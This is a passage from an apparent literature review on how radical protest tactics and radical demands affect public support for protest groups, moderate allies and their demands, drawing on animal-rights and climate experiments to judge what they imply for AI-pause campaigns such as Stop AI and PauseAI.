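Surprisingly, asking for an end to meat reduced support for a group twice as much as throwing entrails and advocating violence did. One likely reason is that most participants ate meat, so No Animals for Food was asking something of them personally. A demand that falls on a handful of companies might reduce support much less, so applying the 1.1 drop to a demand for a pause on training AI models would require further evidence.

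### The effect on the moderate group

The results for the moderate group were quite different. The table shows the group's average support in each of the four conditions, on a seven-point scale for animal rights and a 100-point scale for climate.

| Variable group's agenda | Variable group's tactics | Support for moderate group, animal rights | Support for moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|---|
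| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

When the variable group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. Both increases were statistically significant. The variable group's agenda had no significant effect on that support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues concluded that radical flanks help moderates through their tactics, not their agendas.

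The same formula gives a d of about 0.14 for the effect of tactics in both experiments. The agreement is reassuring because the second experiment used a different movement and the researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. But the effect is small. If a participant who had read about radical tactics were randomly paired with one who had not, the first would be more supportive of the moderate group about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if tactics had no effect.

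In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24, about a quarter as much, so the movement as a whole did not gain. The tradeoff could still be worthwhile if the moderate group is the one negotiating with legislators and nobody expected the radicals to be popular, but it is a bad one if the radicals need members and donations to survive.

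Other results were mildly encouraging for radicals. In the climate experiment, radical tactics made people more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. The effects did not differ between Republicans, Democrats and independents. Radical tactics neither reduced nor increased support for the wider cause, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether participants would cut down on meat and which climate policies they favoured.

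### From contrast to support

Simpson and colleagues explain the benefit to moderates in three steps. People who have just read about a group that throws stones see a group that marches as less radical. Because they think of themselves as reasonable, they then identify more with the marchers. This leads them to support the marchers.

The averages fit this account. In the climate experiment, participants rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical when the variable group's tactics were radical, at 14.94 out of 100 instead of 19.14. They also identified more with the moderate group, at 59.02 instead of 53.78. The researchers found evidence for the whole chain in both experiments using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

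This analysis cannot prove that the steps happened in that order, as the researchers acknowledge. They randomly assigned people to read about different tactics, but they only measured how much people identified with the moderate group. Someone could like People Against Cruelty to Animals for some other reason and then, when asked, say they felt similar to its members. The data would look much the same. A proper test would have to change identification directly, perhaps by telling some participants that the group's members came from towns like theirs. Simpson and colleagues cite earlier research that followed people over time and found that identification affected support more than support affected identification. This makes their order plausible, but it doesn't show that it held here.

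In the climate experiment, radical tactics made the moderate group's agenda look less radical, but a radical agenda did not. If participants were simply contrasting one agenda with another, the demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year should have made education and lobbying for better climate policy look tame. They may instead have formed a general impression of a group as reasonable or unreasonable, and the stones and bottles may have set the standard for that judgment.

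The climate experiment also tested a second way that radical tactics might affect support for the moderate group, through perceived normative support, the belief that other people support a group. Participants who had read about radical tactics thought that more people supported the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues estimated that this belief raised support by between 5.5 and 9.1 points. Since the total rise was under four points, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative. They take this as a sign that there was also some assimilation, in which the radicals' reputation partly carried over to the moderates.

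That is possible, but the evidence is weak. People often assume that others agree with them, so a question about what others think may partly measure the participant's own opinion again. Removing it from the calculation leaves a remainder that is hard to interpret.

### Do agendas really not matter?

The claim that agendas have no effect on moderates is less certain than the claim that tactics do. One reason is that the two manipulations were not equally strong. Participants in the animal rights experiment rated the radical tactics 3.34 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the gap between the two agendas was only 2.30 points. In the climate experiment, the gaps were 46 points for tactics and 26 for agendas. Most of that difference came from the moderate versions. Participants rated the moderate agenda, phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, 40 out of 100 for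 radicalism, and the moderate tactics, marches and teach-ins, 26. The radical agenda was therefore being compared with one that participants also considered fairly radical.

If agendas and tactics are equally useful to moderates for each point of perceived radicalism, a rough calculation suggests that the radical agenda should have raised support for the moderate group by about 0.17 points in the animal rights experiment and about 2.2 points in the climate experiment. The published averages rose by less, about 0.04 and 0.5 points. But with samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from roughly −0.16 to 0.23 and from −2.2 to 3.2, so they include the predicted increases as well as zero and small decreases in support.

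Showing that tactics matter more than agendas requires testing whether the two effects differ from each other, not just finding that one is significant and the other isn't. In neither experiment alone is the difference large enough to rule out chance. Pooling the experiments does favour tactics, so Simpson and colleagues are probably right that tactics matter more, but they have not shown that agendas don't matter.

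The results include some evidence that a radical agenda can also help a moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, participants identified more with the moderate group when the other group had a radical agenda (p = 0.011). Identification rose by about 0.28 points, not much less than the 0.35 points that radical tactics produced. Participants also thought that the moderate group's agenda had more support among other people. The researchers report these effects as exceptions, and the effect on identification was not statistically significant in the climate experiment. The exception for identification is still rather important, because they believe identification leads to support.

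In both experiments, radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group more when the variable group had a moderate agenda. The increases were then 0.42 points in the animal rights experiment and 5.1 points in the climate experiment, compared with 0.05 and 2.6 when the variable group had a radical agenda. The test for whether the effect of tactics depended on the agenda fell just short of significance in the first experiment (p = 0.064) and far short in the second (p = 0.366), so the difference may be noise. If it is real, moderates benefit mainly from groups that use extreme methods for modest ends, and no AI campaign group fits that description. Stop AI belongs in the last row of the table, where adding radical tactics helped moderates least.

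Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because "actions speak louder than words". A group has actually carried out its actions, but it may have written its agenda with its image in mind. This explanation does not fit easily with their first finding, that a radical agenda reduced support for the variable group twice as much as radical tactics did. Participants evidently took the demand to abolish meat seriously and disliked the group for it, rather than discounting it as mere words. The explanation therefore doesn't show why that dislike did so little to help the group they read about next.

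### What the comparison leaves out

In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics combined obstruction with some advocacy of violence. In the climate experiment, they were property damage and attacks on occupied or parked cars. Neither experiment tested nonviolent disruption alone, such as sitting in a road. Such disruption falls somewhere between the moderate and radical versions, so it might benefit moderates less than the radical tactics did, or not at all.

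Simpson and colleagues point out that the timing of the experiments favoured contrast. Participants read about the variable group, answered questions about it, and then went straight on to the moderate group. Someone who has just rated one organisation harshly may rate the next more generously. In ordinary life, months might pass between hearing about a blockade and receiving a leaflet from a different group, and by then a person may remember only that AI protesters block doors. The researchers think a longer gap could produce more assimilation, and they recommend an experiment that varies the gap.

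Participants rated both groups on the same questions, and people sometimes let a first rating influence later ones. The researchers point out that this would have made the two groups' scores more alike, so it cannot explain why the moderate group did better when it followed an unpopular one.

A more important limitation is that every participant read about two groups. The experiments compared a moderate group paired with a radical one to a moderate group paired with another moderate one, and never presented the moderate group alone. If two peaceful groups with similar aims make each other seem less distinctive, some of the measured benefit could come from removing the second moderate group rather than from adding a radical one. The results show only that, in a survey, a moderate group did slightly better alongside a radical group than alongside another moderate one. They don't show whether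 a moderate organisation would be better off if the radicals disappeared.

Participants also knew more about the groups than the public usually does. They received a short account of each group's agenda and tactics, then answered questions to check their understanding. People who see ten seconds of a blockade on the news may not know what the protesters want. Simpson and colleagues suggest that people with so little information may infer one group's tactics or agenda from those of another group in the movement.

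Participants in the animal rights experiment rated the moderate group's tactics at about 2.2 out of 7 for radicalism, so a radical group could do little to make the moderate group look milder. The closest equivalent in AI is an organisation that lobbies for testing and transparency. PauseAI would be a different case, since its tactics are lawful but its demand is large. These experiments did not test whether a group like that benefits from a more radical flank.

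### Replications and later experiments

No later experiment on public support appears to have repeated the full design, which varied both agendas and tactics. Several have repeated the part about tactics, with mixed results.

Dasch and colleagues ran two experiments in 2021, before seeing the results of Simpson and colleagues. In the British one, participants read about students protesting against a university's decision to offer less environmentally friendly food at its events. A peaceful group called PlanetVeg appeared beside either another peaceful group or one whose members harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 beside the peaceful group and 4.12 beside the violent one, an effect size of d = 0.50. In the American experiment, on a campaign to ban fracking in a county, support rose only from 3.56 to 3.83 (d = 0.16). This increase was not significant,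 although participants sympathetic to environmentalism did support the peaceful group significantly more.

The American estimate is nearly the same as the 0.14 in the earlier experiments. It was not statistically significant, but the two relevant conditions had only about 300 people, far too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The British estimate is over three times as large, and one attempt to reproduce it has failed. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, showed the university story to 127 Americans and found a d of 0.03. Kane chose that sample size to detect an effect of 0.50, and his result makes an effect that large unlikely, at least among Americans. It provides almost no evidence for or against an effect of 0.14, which would take about 1,600 participants to detect with the usual 80 per cent probability.

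The British experiment also casts doubt on the first step of the proposed chain. Participants identified more with PlanetVeg when it appeared beside the violent group, as the theory predicts, but they rated it as slightly more extreme rather than less. In the American experiment, the violent group did not significantly change how extreme the peaceful group seemed. People may identify more with the more agreeable of two groups without changing their minds about how radical it is.

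Dasch and colleagues also tested how the presence of a peaceful group affects support for a violent one, a comparison that Simpson and colleagues did not have. In the American experiment, support for the violent group averaged 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. The corresponding fall in the British experiment was small and not significant. A moderate group may therefore make its radical neighbours less popular, an effect that radicals seldom mention when they claim to be helping the moderates.

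How the moderate group responds may matter more than the radical flank itself. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, varied whether a moderate climate group distanced itself from radicals or endorsed their actions. A radical flank increased support for the moderate group only when the moderate group distanced itself. The statistical analysis supported the same explanation as before, that participants saw the group that distanced itself as less radical and so identified with it more. The moderate groups in the American experiments did neither and still gained a little support. The two sets of results are compatible if saying nothing about the radicals has an effect somewhere between those of distancing and endorsement.

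Evidence from outside these experiments is less favourable to violent flanks. In 2025 Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on how radical groups affect public attitudes to moderates. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found effects in both directions and judged that a negative one "seems more likely" when violence is involved. Simpson and colleagues found a positive effect with tactics that included violence or its advocacy. The findings may differ because participants in an online experiment read a neutral paragraph that clearly separates two organisations, while newspapers and political opponents may have good reason to blur the distinction.

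Two other experiments vary tactics alongside something else, but neither varies how radical the demand is. In *An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, 13,301 Australians gave their views on environmental protests, anti-lockdown protests and protests by "sovereign citizens", who deny the government's authority over them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about peaceful marches, disrupted traffic or violent clashes with police. Disruption and violence increased opposition whatever the cause. But protests for the same cause can differ in how radical their demands are, since an environmental march could call for a bicycle lane or for the end of economic growth.

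Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, came closer to varying demands. Leuschner presented 1,003 local politicians with protests that differed in how peaceful and large they were and how actionable their demand was. Peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions. But an actionable demand can also be radical, such as asking a council to close every car park it owns, and the study measured politicians' reactions rather than public support.

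## What do radical tactics do to public support?

Most experiments on protest keep the cause and the demand the same and change only what the protesters do. These experiments consistently find that people think worse of protesters who disrupt daily life or use violence. The results conflict on whether this dislike also reduces support for the protesters' demand and whether it benefits moderate groups.

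### The activist's dilemma

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the best-known work on the subject, reports six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. The participants, who numbered 3,399 according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia, read about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. Some of the protests were moderate, and others were what the researchers call "extreme", meaning that observers see them as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both.

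In all six of Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protest was extreme. In five, their dislike of the tactics also made them less supportive of the movement's central cause. The researchers propose that observers judge the protest immoral, feel less emotional connection to the movement, identify with it less and so support it less. The evidence for this sequence comes from mediation analysis, which cannot prove the order of the steps here or in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

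The definition of "extreme" covers both blocking a highway and vandalising property, so the overall result doesn't show how much harm disruption does alone. But some of the scenarios centred on obstruction. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservative participants became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who used tactics such as blocking a clinic entrance. Liberal participants reacted the same way to anti-Trump protesters who held up carloads of his supporters on the way to a campaign event. People evidently didn't forgive the tactics just because they agreed with the cause. The clinic blockade is the closest scenario in this research to Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's doors.

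The activist's dilemma is that the actions most likely to win publicity and put pressure on institutions are also likely to lose public support. Feinberg and colleagues tested only the loss of support. They took the claim about publicity from earlier research, and their experiments could not test it because every participant read about a protest.

Many activists may not think they face a dilemma. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and they generally expected it to increase public support. The researchers chose these activists from 2,000 applicants, so they may not be typical.

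### Support for the protesters

Studies that compare a march with a blockade usually change several things at once, such as the crowd's size and location. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, tried to isolate the effect of obstruction. In June 2023 they showed about 1,700 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about an unannounced climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version, the activists gathered in a park beside the ministry. In another, they blocked the adjacent street. The third added a driver who used force against a protester.

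Participants rated the protesters' actions at 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 11 when they stayed in the park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. Nobody in either report was violent or damaged anything, so obstruction alone lowered the rating by about two points. When the driver intervened, the rating was 5.6, not significantly different from 5.9. Joly and colleagues had expected the attack to win the activists some sympathy, as attacks on civil rights marchers did in the 1960s. For ethical reasons they had described only mild force, and a more brutal attack might have had a different effect.

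*An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics*, which surveyed 13,301 Australians, found that disruptive tactics reduced support for protests about other causes as well as climate. Support also varied by cause. Environmental protests had the most support, while protests against lockdowns and vaccination met the strongest opposition. Belief in conspiracy theories, however, increased support for violent protest relative to the other tactics. The researchers asked about support for the protests themselves, so a respondent who opposed a traffic blockade could still have agreed with the protesters' cause.

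An experiment suggests that extreme tactics reduce support for the activist group that uses them, and that more extreme tactics reduce it more. For *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. They described a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure, and compared the answers with those of a control group.

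Violence against people and property lowers support too. In one version of each experiment by Dasch and colleagues, both protest groups were violent. Support for PlanetVeg, the British student group, averaged 3.36 out of 7 when both groups were peaceful and 2.57 when both were violent. Support for the American anti-fracking group, which burned two company cars in the violent version, averaged 3.56 and 2.65. Both drops are a little over half a standard deviation. They can't be compared directly with the two-point drop in Germany, because Joly and colleagues asked people to rate an action, while Dasch and colleagues measured willingness to help a group.

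In the American experiment, sympathisers reacted most strongly to the main group's use of violence. When the other group was violent, a peaceful main group had 1.84 points more support than a violent one among people with strong environmental views, and 0.83 points more among people with weak environmental views. This may be partly because people who would never have joined the group had little support to withdraw. For a small organisation that depends on sympathisers, their reaction could matter more than the national average.

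A group can lose favour with the average person and still raise more money, because a few thousand enthusiastic donors can pay for a campaign that most of the public dislikes. Faunalytics' *Do Protests Need To Make Sense To Make Money?* summarises a study in which disruptiveness had a stronger effect on donations than on media coverage.

Hunger strikes may not reduce public support as much as blockades do. Joly and colleagues cite a 2019 laboratory study by Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch, in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used demonstrations or hunger strikes. Blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference. A rebel group is a poor comparison for a few people fasting outside Anthropic's offices, since readers may be relieved to learn that rebels are doing anything peaceful. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the public will treat all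 unusual tactics alike.

### Support for the demand

Joly and colleagues found that people had a lower opinion of the protesters' actions when they blocked a street than when they protested in a park, but found no significant difference in support for their demands. This held among men and women, older and younger people, regular car users, and voters on both left and right.

Two other papers report similar results. Nylund and colleagues gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain descriptions of climate protests. Some described peaceful rallies, and others described activists blockading and spray-painting property. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for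 climate action.

Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested whether radical protest affects donations. Their 1,907 British participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, read about either a moderate or a radical climate protest, and then chose how much of the money to give to a climate charity. Those who read about the radical protest rated it less acceptable (42 out of 100, compared with 58 for the moderate one) and less effective. They gave 20.9 per cent of their earnings, compared with 22.1 per cent in the moderate group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly four percentage points to a rise of one and a half. Donations may also be a poor guide to support for a protest's demands, since people may well give to a tree-planting scheme while opposing a ban on oil drilling.

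Asking people directly how protests affect them gives a much gloomier picture. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* found that 46 per cent of respondents said disruptive tactics such as stopping traffic reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, while 13 per cent said they increased it. But reminding some respondents of these protests in an experiment did not shift their beliefs about climate change. People may answer the direct question by expressing annoyance, so a poll in which half the public says blockades reduced their support is weak evidence that blockades had that effect.

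The extreme tactics in the French experiment, however, reduced support for both the group and climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. They also made people less willing to join the climate movement.

Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, found what she describes as a small backlash against protesters' specific demand. She asked two groups the same questions about political issues and climate policy, but one group first read a news article about a disruptive, nonviolent climate protest. In the Danish case, activists had blocked a road to oppose new motorways. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports that people who read about the protest became more likely to support new motorways. Their wider concern about climate change and their willingness to act on it stayed the same.

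A later British study by Vandeweerdt and a collaborator found the opposite effect on support for policy. The preliminary results are in Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests over the two years to October 2025, picked 100 at random, favouring widely read ones, and showed each to about 26 people. The 2,573 readers were more likely than 649 people who read no article to support three environmental policies, including an end to sales of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035. Support was 3 per cent higher among readers, against a baseline of 47 per cent. Readers were also less likely to call themselves environmentalists, by 5 per cent against a baseline of 54 per cent, though some may have meant only that they were not like the people in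 the article.

Most studies of actual protests have not found a backlash. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and near the end of a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Support for climate policies did not fall. Streyczek's *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (2025) used the dates and places of protests in Germany by Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, and found that the protests had no direct effect on environmental attitudes or support for the Green Party.

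Together, these results suggest that nonviolent disruption has a small effect on support for a demand, and that the effect can be positive or negative. The French and Danish results count against the more confident claim that disruption has no effect on that support, although the German experiment alone would justify that claim.

### The issue's prominence

An issue's prominence is how important people think it is compared with other issues. It differs from agreement, because a voter can favour strict rules on AI without considering them when choosing a candidate.

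Disruption does raise an issue's prominence. In the Copenhagen study, people who read about a protest were between 10 and 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major problem, and Vandeweerdt says this effect was considerably larger than the backlash against the demand. In her British study, the share of people naming the environment as a top national problem rose by 13 per cent from a baseline of 13 per cent. This probably means 13 percentage points, since a rise from 13 to under 15 per cent would be hard to detect in samples of that size.

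The effect extends beyond climate protests. Rogers, Özden and colleagues polled the British public about Animal Rising's disruption of the 2023 Grand National, the country's biggest horse race. The treatment of animals became a significantly more prominent issue, but the results on people's attitudes to animals were mixed.

Prominence is also the easiest of these outcomes to change. If an interviewer asks someone about important problems a minute after they read about a climate protest, they may name climate change because it is on their mind. They may not name it a month later. Vandeweerdt and her collaborator accept that prominence fluctuates more than the other attitudes they measured, and consider the small shift in policy support more important.

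These experiments cannot show how many people would have heard about a quieter protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, makes this objection to the research on the activist's dilemma. Extreme protests may win less support from each person who sees them, but far more people see them. His point amounts to a simple calculation:

change in public support = share of the public reached × average change among those reached

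A less persuasive protest could raise public support more if it reaches more people. In a hypothetical case, a march reaches 2 per cent of the public and raises support for its demand by 4 percentage points among them, which raises national support by 0.08 points. A blockade that reaches half the public and raises support among them by only 1 point raises national support by 0.5 points, about six times as much.

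The argument works only if the blockade is at least slightly persuasive. If it lowers support by 1 point among the people it reaches, national support falls by 0.5 points, and more coverage makes the loss larger. Comparing a blockade with a march cannot show whether it is persuasive, because a blockade may do worse than a march and still do better than no protest. Testing Ozden's objection therefore requires experiments that include people who read about no protest, and the results of those experiments conflict on support for the demand.

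Making a policy more prominent could still be worth losing a little public support. If 70 per cent of voters already support a policy that politicians ignore, activists might accept a fall to 68 per cent in return for making it an election issue. The same two-point fall would be a poor trade if support stood at 51 per cent, because the policy would lose its majority.

### Moderate allies

The main evidence that nonviolent disruption helps moderate groups comes from a study of Just Stop Oil, which wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its members spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for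 Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent in about two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more.

The study followed a real campaign and measured opinion of a real moderate group, unlike the experiments, which used invented groups. But it had no control group, because researchers could not randomly assign which Britons heard about the M25 protests. The annual United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, and its coverage might have made any environmental charity more popular.

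The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Someone who started following environmental news that month would have heard more about both the blockades and the conference. Answering a first survey about climate groups could also have made participants notice those groups in the news and feel more familiar with them by the second survey.

The paper's title describes the protests as "linked" to greater support, but campaigners have described the result more confidently. Writing in Big Issue, the director of Social Change Lab, where three of the paper's four authors have worked, said that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) converts the rise into 2.02 million additional supporters. The fund gives money to disruptive climate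 groups and has funded Social Change Lab. Its total assumes that the rise in the sample held exactly for the whole country, though none of this makes the survey wrong.

Experiments on nonviolent disruption have not reproduced the increase in support for more moderate groups. In the French experiment, reading about extreme tactics did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. Joly and colleagues found no significant change in feelings towards Fridays for Future, a youth movement known for school strikes and marches, or towards Last Generation, even though the report described the kind of blockade that group was famous for.

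Dasch and colleagues' experiments are about violence, so they cannot settle whether a blockade helps moderates. The peaceful group's gain was significant only in the British experiment. The researchers also asked American participants about the anti-fracking movement as a whole, and the tactics made no difference to their answers. The researchers think the question may have confused people because the article described two groups and no overall movement.

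A moderate group therefore can't count on gaining support from another group's blockade. It also has little reason to expect serious damage, at least from a single nonviolent protest. The Austrian experiment suggests that the moderate group's own response affects the outcome.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict concerns support for the demand. The table sets out four experiments on that question.

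| Experiment | Tactic | Compared with | Support for the demand or related policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, invented report | Street blockade | Protest in a park | No significant change |
| France, invented protests | Occupation, transport blockade or damage to infrastructure | Control group | Lower |
| Denmark, motorway protest | Road blockade | No article | Lower |
| Britain, 100 real articles | Various, mostly by Just Stop Oil | No article | Higher |

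Part of the difference between the two results comes from the comparison groups. Joly and colleagues compared a protest with the same protest plus a blockade, so their result measures the effect of obstruction. Vandeweerdt's Danish participants either read about a blockade or read nothing. Some may have turned against the activists' demand simply because the article reminded them that they liked motorways, and a report of a peaceful march could have had the same effect.

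The British and Danish studies both compared readers with people who read nothing, so their opposite results must have another cause. The Danish question was about the motorways that the activists wanted to stop, while the British questions covered environmental policies in general. Most of the British articles were about Just Stop Oil, whose main demand concerned oil and gas licences. A reader could easily come away more worried about the environment but less willing to give the protesters what they asked for. The real articles also discussed harsh legal measures against activists at some length, which may have created some sympathy for them.

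Sample size could explain the difference between Germany and France. The German experiment had about 570 people in each group, so it would often fail to detect a change smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The French experiment had about 1,600 in each group, if its groups were equal in size, and could detect a change half as large. Blockades might therefore cause the same slight fall in support for demands in both countries, with only the French experiment large enough to detect it. The German participants were also volunteers who were more left-wing than the population, and 67 per cent of them were men, though the results looked similar in the groups that the sample underrepresented.

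How people respond to a protest also depends on what they already know about the group. By June 2023 Germans had seen months of coverage of Last Generation activists gluing themselves to roads. Of the people who read about the protest in the park, 23 per cent later said that the activists had blocked a street. A single invented report was unlikely to change people's existing views of climate activists. An unfamiliar group might gain or lose more support from a blockade than a notorious group would.

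Finally, most experiments measure opinion within minutes. In Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, disruptive animal rights protests damaged attitudes in the short term, but the organisation's other research suggested that this backlash does not last. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, followed 832 people before, during and after Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London, and concluded that the protests had strengthened environmental attitudes. They combined the panel with an experiment on media reports, which supports their conclusion more firmly than a before-and-after survey alone would.

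### Has anyone tested AI protests?

No published experiment appears to have varied the tactics of an AI protest, for example by comparing a march with a blockade. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal, Social Change Lab stated that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Researchers have since compared ways of describing the harm that AI might do. Trippenbach and colleagues did so in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), and Social Change Lab did so in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

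The public's dislike of disruptive protesters is the finding most likely to apply to AI protests, because it has appeared in several countries and for causes with very different supporters. The dislike could be weaker or stronger, though. Joly and colleagues argue that traffic blockades are unpopular partly because they trap people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A blockade of an AI company's entrance mainly affects the company and its staff, so the public might mind it less. The clinic blockade is a reason to doubt this, since it also had a specific target and still reduced support for the activists.

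The value of publicity is harder to predict. Trippenbach and colleagues noted in November 2025 that the public broadly favoured strong regulation of AI but ranked it low among its concerns. A protest that drew attention to the issue would have been especially useful then. Interest in the danger from AI has since risen sharply, so a blockade would add less now. AI protests may not need to be disruptive to make the news. *Go Mobilize*, which compares them with the campaign against genetically modified food, observes that small ones have already attracted a lot of coverage for their size.

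If the Danish pattern held for AI, a blockade in support of a ban would make people more likely to name AI as a major problem and slightly less likely to support the ban. A poll that asked only about concern would make the blockade look successful, so researchers would have to ask about the ban itself to detect the backlash.

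## What do radical demands do to public support?

Campaigners can lose supporters by asking for too much, even if they never break a law. In Simpson and colleagues' experiment, this happened to a group that wanted to abolish meat. But a demand can be far from current policy and still be popular, as a pause in AI development seems to be.

### Adding an extreme option

Political strategists apply the idea of contrast to policies as well as to groups. They often cite Joseph Overton, who gave his name to the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. On this view, activists can move the window by arguing for policies outside it.

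Six survey experiments on American politics support part of the argument. Every participant saw a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative policy on the same issue. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw an extreme policy, and in the last study some saw extreme policies from both sides. Participants placed the policies on an ideological scale and ranked them. An extreme policy made the moderate policy on its own side look more centrist, and more people then preferred that moderate policy.

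Suppose one party proposes a minimum wage of $10 an hour and another proposes $15. A voter who prefers the middle option has none to choose. If someone then proposes $25, the $15 plan becomes the middle option, and the voter may pick it without having changed their mind about wages. The experiments fit this account, because the extreme policies changed only how participants saw the other options, not their own positions on the issues. The size of the effect varied between samples, perhaps because online workers read the questions more attentively than polling panel members did.

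Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant gain for a moderate group when another group in its movement had a radical agenda. This is compatible with the results of the policy experiments, because ranking policies is a different task from saying how much you support an organisation. A policy can win more first choices because its rival now looks further away, without anyone feeling warmer towards the people proposing it. Participants in those experiments also judged proposals rather than groups, so they had little reason to hold an extreme proposal against the moderates.

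PauseAI's demand might therefore help a bill on model testing when legislators are choosing between that bill and nothing, even if the demand doesn't improve the reputation of the group that wrote the bill.

### McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

In 2012 the environmentalist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. 350.org, the climate group he founded, then launched a campaign for universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Student campaigners mostly used conventional tactics such as petitions, although some held sit-ins. The campaign stood out for its demand and its language, because other climate groups wanted limits on carbon without treating one industry as the enemy.

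Schifeling and Hoffman studied the campaign's effect on the climate debate by using software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015, and described their results in The Conversation. They began by tracking mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment (Vox, 2017). Coverage of divestment grew quickly, and policy ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained ground in the debate. Business publications adopted the terms "stranded assets", investments that would lose their value if the world stopped burning fossil fuels, and "unburnable carbon", the reserves that companies would have to leave in the ground. The campaign affected the companies themselves much less. By 2017 only a limited number of institutions had sold their holdings, and share prices showed little effect.

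This is good evidence that divestment became a prominent topic, but weaker evidence that McKibben caused the other changes. His article drew on a 2011 report on unburnable carbon by the think tank Carbon Tracker, so financial journalists could have found the idea without him. The collection of articles also starts in 2011, just after Congress had failed to pass a major bill on cap-and-trade, a system of tradable pollution permits, so any renewed interest would look like a breakthrough. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman says that few journalists had previously written about stranded assets or cap-and-trade, but newspapers covered the bill heavily when Congress debated it in 2009 and 2010.

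Schifeling and Hoffman think a demand can also be too radical to have this effect. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, with its calls to "shred capitalism", had far less influence on the coverage. That may be because Klein asked for too much, but it may also be because she was promoting a book, while 350.org had students raising the issue on many campuses.

News coverage can change without changing what the public wants. In survey experiments in the United States, India and South Africa, researchers gave some participants a text or a video about the divestment movement, which they predicted would increase support for climate policies. It had no detectable effect, or one too small to matter, and it barely altered opinions of fossil fuel companies. The participants learned about institutions selling their shares, not about McKibben's attack on the industry, so his language could still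 have persuaded some people. But the result agrees with the experiments on extreme policies. Radical demands seem better at changing which options people discuss and compare than at changing what they want.

### Demands and slogans

A slogan can sound more radical than the demand behind it. In 2020, American activists used "defund the police" for plans that ranged from shifting some police funding into social services to abolishing police forces. Someone who told a pollster they opposed defunding the police might have supported shifting some of the funding. To find out whether people dislike the slogan or the policy, researchers have to describe the same policy in different words.

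On 3 April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". A pause was supported by 69 per cent and opposed by 13 per cent.

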